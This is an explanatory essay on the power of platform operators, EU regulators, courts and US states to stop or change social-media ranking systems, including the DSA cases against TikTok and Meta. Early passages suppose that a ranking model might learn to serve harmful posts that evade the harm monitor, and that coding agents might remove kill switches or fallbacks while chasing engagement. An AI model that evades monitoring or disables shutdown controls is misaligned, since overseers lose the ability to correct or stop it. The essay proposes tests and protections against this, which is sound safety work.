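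An operator can stop the ranking without stopping the service, as Twitter did for its holdout group and Meta did for the participants in its 2020 experiment. All of these users could still read posts and send messages. The two stoppages also show that most people can bear to lose a service for several hours. These cases don't show whether an operator could do without its ranking permanently, because each was either small or short.

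The entrenchment argument is about what people are willing to do, but it is easy to confuse with the claim that the software itself would resist. There is ample evidence of commercial reluctance. In 2020, for example, Zuckerberg required that a change to reduce false content not materially lower engagement.

There seems to be no documented case of a ranking system learning to avoid shutdown. A ranking model produces scores and has no access to the shutdown controls. The programs at Meta that ignore shutdown signals do so because engineers wrote them that way. A model trained for long-term reward could in principle learn to favour harmful posts that the operator's monitoring misses, because those posts would not trigger an interruption. To test for this, an operator could switch one random group of users to the fallback whenever measured harm passed a limit, and never switch a second group.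 If a model trained on the first group began to choose posts that scored low on the harm measure but that human reviewers judged just as harmful, it would have learned to avoid the interruption without reducing the harm.

AI agents that write ranking code have more opportunity to disable shutdown switches than a ranking model does, because the switches are part of the code they edit. An agent searching for higher engagement might remove a fallback that appears to do nothing but slow the app down. NetEase keeps its guardrails in separate programs that its agents can't override, and an operator could protect kill switches the same way.

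Operators could address much of the entrenchment argument by rehearsing a shutdown of the ranking system. Meta already tests its knobs on all users every quarter. If it also switched the main feed in one country to a fallback for an hour and published the effects on load, views of harmful content and revenue, outsiders would know far more about whether the feed can run without ranking.

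## What can governments and courts force a platform to change?

An operator may be able to change or stop its ranking system but not want to. Governments and courts can order it to act, fine it or, in extreme cases, cut it off from its users. The EU's Digital Services Act is the broadest law for this purpose, but by the end of November 2026 there seems to have been no final decision under it on how a social network ranks posts.

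### From risk assessment to penalty

Article 34 of the European Union's DSA (*Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2022) requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to fundamental rights and, according to legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, to elections, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Platforms must consider whether the design of their ranking contributes to any of these.

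Article 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to reduce the risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. These can include adapting the ranking system, but the platform gets to choose the measures first. Under Article 41, in the text from the Council of the EU, each platform also needs compliance officers who are independent of the teams running the service. Their head reports directly to top management, which must approve the company's risk strategy at least once a year. Facebook's civic integrity team was in a weaker position in 2020, when it needed the public policy team's approval. But compliance officers can only monitor, advise and warn, and the DSA doesn't give them the power to change a weight in the ranking score.

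If the European Commission suspects a breach, it can take these steps:

1. It opens formal proceedings and gathers evidence, for example by demanding internal documents and interviewing experts.
2. It sends the platform preliminary findings, which set out its provisional view that the platform has broken the law.
3. The platform may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing. The Commission also consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators.
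4. The Commission can make the platform's own promises legally binding, or issue a non-compliance decision. It can then impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, depending on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach.
5. If the platform still doesn't comply, the Commission can add penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

As a last resort, a national regulator can ask a court to restrict access to the service for four weeks at a time, but only if the other powers have failed, the breach is causing serious harm, and it involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety. A feed that keeps teenagers awake is very unlikely to meet that test, so a fine is the strongest realistic penalty in most ranking cases.

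### Crises and feeds without profiling

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act covers emergencies. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 36 DSA*, the European Commission can require large platforms to assess whether they contribute significantly to a serious threat, and to take measures against it. A platform might respond by limiting long reshare chains, as Facebook considered doing in countries at risk of violence.

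EU negotiators added this power in March 2022, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* (2023). *Civil Society To EU*, a statement by the digital rights group Access Now, warned that the draft would let the Commission declare an emergency on its own and demand undefined measures. The final version has more safeguards. The Commission needs a recommendation from the Board, the measures last up to three months at first, and the platform chooses which ones to use.

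Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer users at least one feed that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict their interests. A chronological feed would qualify, as would a list of the most popular posts. In *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court dismissed Amazon's request to annul its status as a very large platform, or at least to free it from this duty.

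### Three findings against TikTok

The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok on 19 February 2024, according to IT-Online, and issued the first of three preliminary findings on the app's design on 6 February 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised ranking as addictive features. The Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night, and of offering screen-time tools that users can easily dismiss. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the ranking.

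In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 06/02/2026* (2026), a spokesman said that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 spend four to five hours a day on TikTok. This shows heavy use, but not how much of it the design caused, or how much the ranking contributed compared with autoplay. Computer Weekly's *European Commission* reports that TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

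The second finding, of 24 July, concerns minors' accounts. Minors can make their accounts public, and TikTok can then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user. According to dawn.fi's *Euroopan komissio julkaisi alustavia havaintoja TikTokin käytännöistä* (2026), a Finnish news report, the Commission fears this could lead to unwanted contact, grooming and bullying. It wants TikTok to show minors' videos by default only to people they have accepted, and to keep these videos out of the For You feed. Engineers could do this with a simple filter on the creator's age, but teenagers who make videos would lose most of their potential audience.

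The third finding, of 6 November, is about the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which people who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image receive more and more of them. According to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law, the Commission found that TikTok had not adequately assessed this risk, that its measures to vary the feed did too little, and that its algorithm gave more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices.

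The Commission suggested that TikTok rely more on explicit preferences, disable viewing time as a signal, make user controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. A small example shows how the first two changes could work. Suppose a user watches diet videos to the end but has pressed "Not Interested" on several of them. The system now compares a diet video with one about pottery, using invented weights:

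| Part of the score | Diet video | Pottery video |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted viewing time (0.01 points per second) | 0.40 (40 seconds) | 0.15 (15 seconds) |
| Predicted chance of a like (1 point) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Penalty for earlier "Not Interested" presses | −0.20 | 0 |
| **Score now** | **0.22** | **0.21** |
| Score without viewing time | −0.18 | 0.06 |
| Score with the penalty doubled | 0.02 | 0.21 |

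Either change puts the pottery video first. But viewing time, like any dropped signal, could still affect the feed through the model's inputs or a close substitute, such as whether the user finished the video. A final decision would have to specify which of these uses TikTok must stop. Stopping all of them would leave the system with little information about people who never press a button, and it might show them more of whatever is popular.

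The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed* reports that a senior EU official admitted the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model. TikTok rejected the findings as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos*. Independent tests of the "Not Interested" button partly support each side, because its effect was large but didn't always last. In a 30 November round-up, the European Commission (2026) still called the breach preliminary, and no later decision seems to be public.

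### Meta and the choice of feed

The Commission reached a similar preliminary view of Facebook and Instagram on 10 July 2026, about 26 months after opening proceedings against Meta. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) suggests turning off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and making the ranking "less engagement-oriented". Anyone can check whether autoplay is off, but the ranking request includes no measure, so Meta could cut one score weight by 1% and claim to have complied. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), a legal commentary, says the finding has a contestable legal basis and is better understood as strategic and symbolic. The Commission is still separately investigating rabbit holes on both platforms.

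Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has been investigating since May 2026 whether Facebook and Instagram make it easy to choose a feed without profiling, or use manipulative interface designs ("dark patterns") to steer people away from it. Meta denies any breach and says it has made substantial changes, according to The Irish Times' *Instagram and Facebook are being investigated over content recommender systems*.

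Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, recounts how the digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta before the Dutch election of 29 October 2025. When users chose a chronological feed, Meta's apps switched them back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. On 2 October, the District Court of Amsterdam gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choice and make the option directly accessible.

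Meta replied that this was impossible because the changes were radical and would take at least six to twelve months. It also argued that any order should end with the election, in which case it would never have had to make the changes. After an extension, Meta introduced them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling, although technical problems delayed them until mid-March for about 4% of users. The day before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped all but its procedural objections. The appeal court upheld the ruling in March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million.

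The court made Meta visibly change its feed controls in half the shortest time the company had claimed to need. But by then the election that had justified the urgent hearing was almost ten weeks past. The order protects only users in the Netherlands, and it leaves the profiled ranking unchanged for everyone who doesn't switch away from it.

### When a platform gives way

The DSA's quickest result concerned TikTok Lite, a version of the app that let users in France and Spain earn points towards shopping vouchers by watching and liking videos. TikTok had launched the rewards without first assessing their risks. The Commission opened proceedings on 22 April 2024 and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok withdrew them two days later. On 5 August, 105 days after opening proceedings, the Commission made TikTok's promise to keep the rewards out of the EU legally binding.

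The case was unusually easy because the rewards were new, TikTok could remove them without changing its ranking model, and it had missed a clear legal step. Viewing time, by contrast, is central to how the For You feed works, so TikTok has much more reason to fight changes to its role.

In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay US states up to $17.1 billion to settle lawsuits claiming that its platforms had harmed young people, according to IBTimes UK's *Google, Meta and TikTok Sue To Block California Law*. Under the settlement, teenagers can choose a non-algorithmic feed, and their parents can make it the default. A settlement avoids years of appeals, but it binds only the company that signs it. Part of the payment depended on YouTube and TikTok adopting the same measures, and neither joined.

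### Changing the owner or deleting the model

The United States went further with TikTok by forcing a change of ownership. Its government feared that China could use the algorithm to influence what Americans see. Fabbri describes the September 2025 plan, in which the new American company's security partners would retrain and monitor the algorithm and a joint venture would control it. The joint venture took over in January 2026.

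There seems to be no public account of what the retraining changed. Training on American data may remove patterns that the model learned elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether anyone has manipulated the score weights or filters, which are separate from the model. The new owners also gain the old owners' influence over the feed, and public evidence doesn't yet show whether anyone is using it.

US regulators can also order companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, made the photo app developer Everalbum destroy its face recognition models for misleading users about how it used their photos. Because that order rested on how Everalbum had obtained and used the data, a similar order would be hard to apply to a ranking model trained on lawfully collected clicks, however harmful its rankings were. US regulators do not seem to have ordered any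 large social network to delete its main ranking model.

### California's limits and free speech

California's Assembly Bill 1709, which the governor signed in September 2026, bars platforms from giving users under 16 autoplay or an "addictive feed", defined as one that uses information about the user or their device to recommend, select or prioritise other users' posts. Knowing violations carry penalties of up to $50,000 per affected minor, according to da Costa's *Meta, Google, and TikTok Sue California Over Teen Social Media Law*, so a violation affecting 10,000 minors could cost up to $500 million.

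Google, Meta and TikTok sued California separately on 4 November over a law that the state presents as child protection, about eight weeks before it was due to take effect. They argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post. Ortutay's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California over law designed to protect children* quotes a TikTok statement comparing the company's feed to the way bookstores and television networks choose what to offer. By 6 November no court had ruled.

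A government's power to change a platform's ranking depends largely on whether the ranking is a form of editorial judgement or a product feature. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content standards as protected expression. It did not decide whether the same applies to feeds that respond only to user behaviour. Real feeds combine the two. They may demote misinformation, which expresses the company's judgement, and also use predictions, such as whether a 14-year-old will watch for 40 seconds, which express much less of it. A court might therefore protect some parts of the ranking and let the state restrict others.

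Procedure has also slowed these cases. California's earlier law, from 2024, limits personalised feeds for minors without parental consent. A federal appeals court ruled that the trade group NetChoice couldn't challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf, according to *TikTok, Meta та Google судяться з Каліфорнією через закон* on the Ukrainian legal news site sud.ua. TikTok, Meta and Google then filed their own suits in November 2025. Da Costa notes that if one company wins against the new law, the others wouldn't automatically benefit.

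The digital rights group EFF has criticized the California law, as have platforms. Mint's *Meta, Google and TikTok sue California over new law* (2026) reports EFF's warning that age checks could force companies to collect more data and make it harder for teenagers and adults to stay anonymous.

### Off switches and state control

Since March 2022, China's rules on recommendation algorithms have required operators to let users either choose results that don't depend on their personal characteristics or turn algorithmic recommendations off. Users must also be able to select or delete the labels that the system uses to describe them. On paper, these requirements resemble Article 38 of the DSA but apply to many more companies.

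China's rules let users turn off personalized recommendations, but they also require operators to promote "mainstream values" and to place approved kinds of content in prominent positions, such as home pages and lists of trending topics. Users cannot opt out of this government influence over what they see. Operators must register any system that can influence public opinion with the authorities.

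Democratic governments could also misuse power over feeds. The risk seems lowest when a rule applies to every subject. A ban on ranking by viewing time affects cooking videos and political ones in the same way, so an official can't use it to hide a particular opinion. Limits on repeated videos about sadness are harder to keep neutral, because someone has to decide which videos count. A classifier might count a video by a person recovering from depression, although some viewers would find it helpful.

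### Proof, verification and delay

The DSA makes harm somewhat easier to establish than an ordinary lawsuit does. The Commission can rely on a foreseeable risk that the platform failed to assess or reduce, without showing that a feed made a particular teenager ill. It still needs evidence about cause and effect to choose a remedy that works. The best evidence would come from TikTok, if it stopped using viewing time to rank videos for a random group of users and compared their feeds and well-being with those of others.

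Checking compliance would also be difficult. If the Commission banned viewing time as a signal, auditors could run pairs of artificial accounts, one that lingers over diet videos and another that leaves every video after the same few seconds. If TikTok complied, the two feeds should differ no more than those of two identical accounts. The test would require many pairs, as earlier audits of TikTok did, and auditors would have to repeat it after TikTok retrained its model.

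In *Commission’s preliminary findings against TikTok under the DSA is a good step* (2026), the consumer organisation BEUC wrote that enforcement "remains slow". The Commission took 991 days from opening its TikTok case to reach even a preliminary view of the For You ranking. Fabbri considers two explanations for the Commission's caution about ranking rules. One is pressure from the Trump administration, though he doubts that this is sufficient, since the EU has fined Apple and Meta under another law. The other is a lack of technical knowledge. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to model how users and ranking systems affect each other.

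Delay also weakens the threat of a fine. Suppose a platform expects a decision after three years, with a 50% chance of the maximum fine of 6% of annual turnover. The expected fine is 3% of annual turnover, or 1% per year of delay. Keeping the disputed design is more profitable if it adds more than 1% of turnover to the platform's profit each year. Actual fines may be much lower than the maximum. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, according to Economx's *Veszélyben a TikTok Európában?*, a Hungarian report, but the fine concerned blue checkmarks, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not ranking.

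### Enforceable limits on optimisation

A government could set limits on the harm that any design may cause, instead of investigating designs one at a time. Lubin and Gilbert (2023), in *Accountability Infrastructure*, propose this by analogy with public health, which developed ways to measure and reduce the harms of industrialisation in the 19th century. They distinguish acute harms, such as one user's threat against another, from structural harms that build up across a population. Moderators can remove a threat, but they have no single post to remove when thousands of individually harmless videos affect someone's sleep.

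Lubin and Gilbert propose that platforms measure effects on the population's health in randomised trials as part of product development. A "do no harm" standard would apply alongside growth targets, and platforms could optimise for whatever they liked until a trial showed meaningful damage. Lubin and Gilbert would start with mental health and social trust, where they expect the most agreement about what counts as harm. Companies could use this system to regulate themselves, or governments could use it to set binding limits.

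In practice, such a limit would be a guardrail metric that the operator can't loosen by itself. For example, a regulator could bar any change that worsens a standard depression score by 0.02 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve and 10% of users are above the level that suggests depression, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 10.35%, which is 350,000 more people on a platform with 100 million users. By the rule operators use to plan A/B tests, detecting the shift reliably would take 16 / 0.02² = 40,000 survey answers per group. A large platform could collect that many for its most important changes.

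It couldn't do so for 10,000 experiments a year, and many small changes could each pass while their combined effect exceeded the limit. A long-term holdout would catch some of that combined effect. People who feel worst may also be the least likely to answer a survey. The operator would run the trials and hold the data, so a regulator would need the power to choose the questions and inspect the raw results. Somebody would also have to defend 0.02 in public, including to the teenagers and parents on either side of it.
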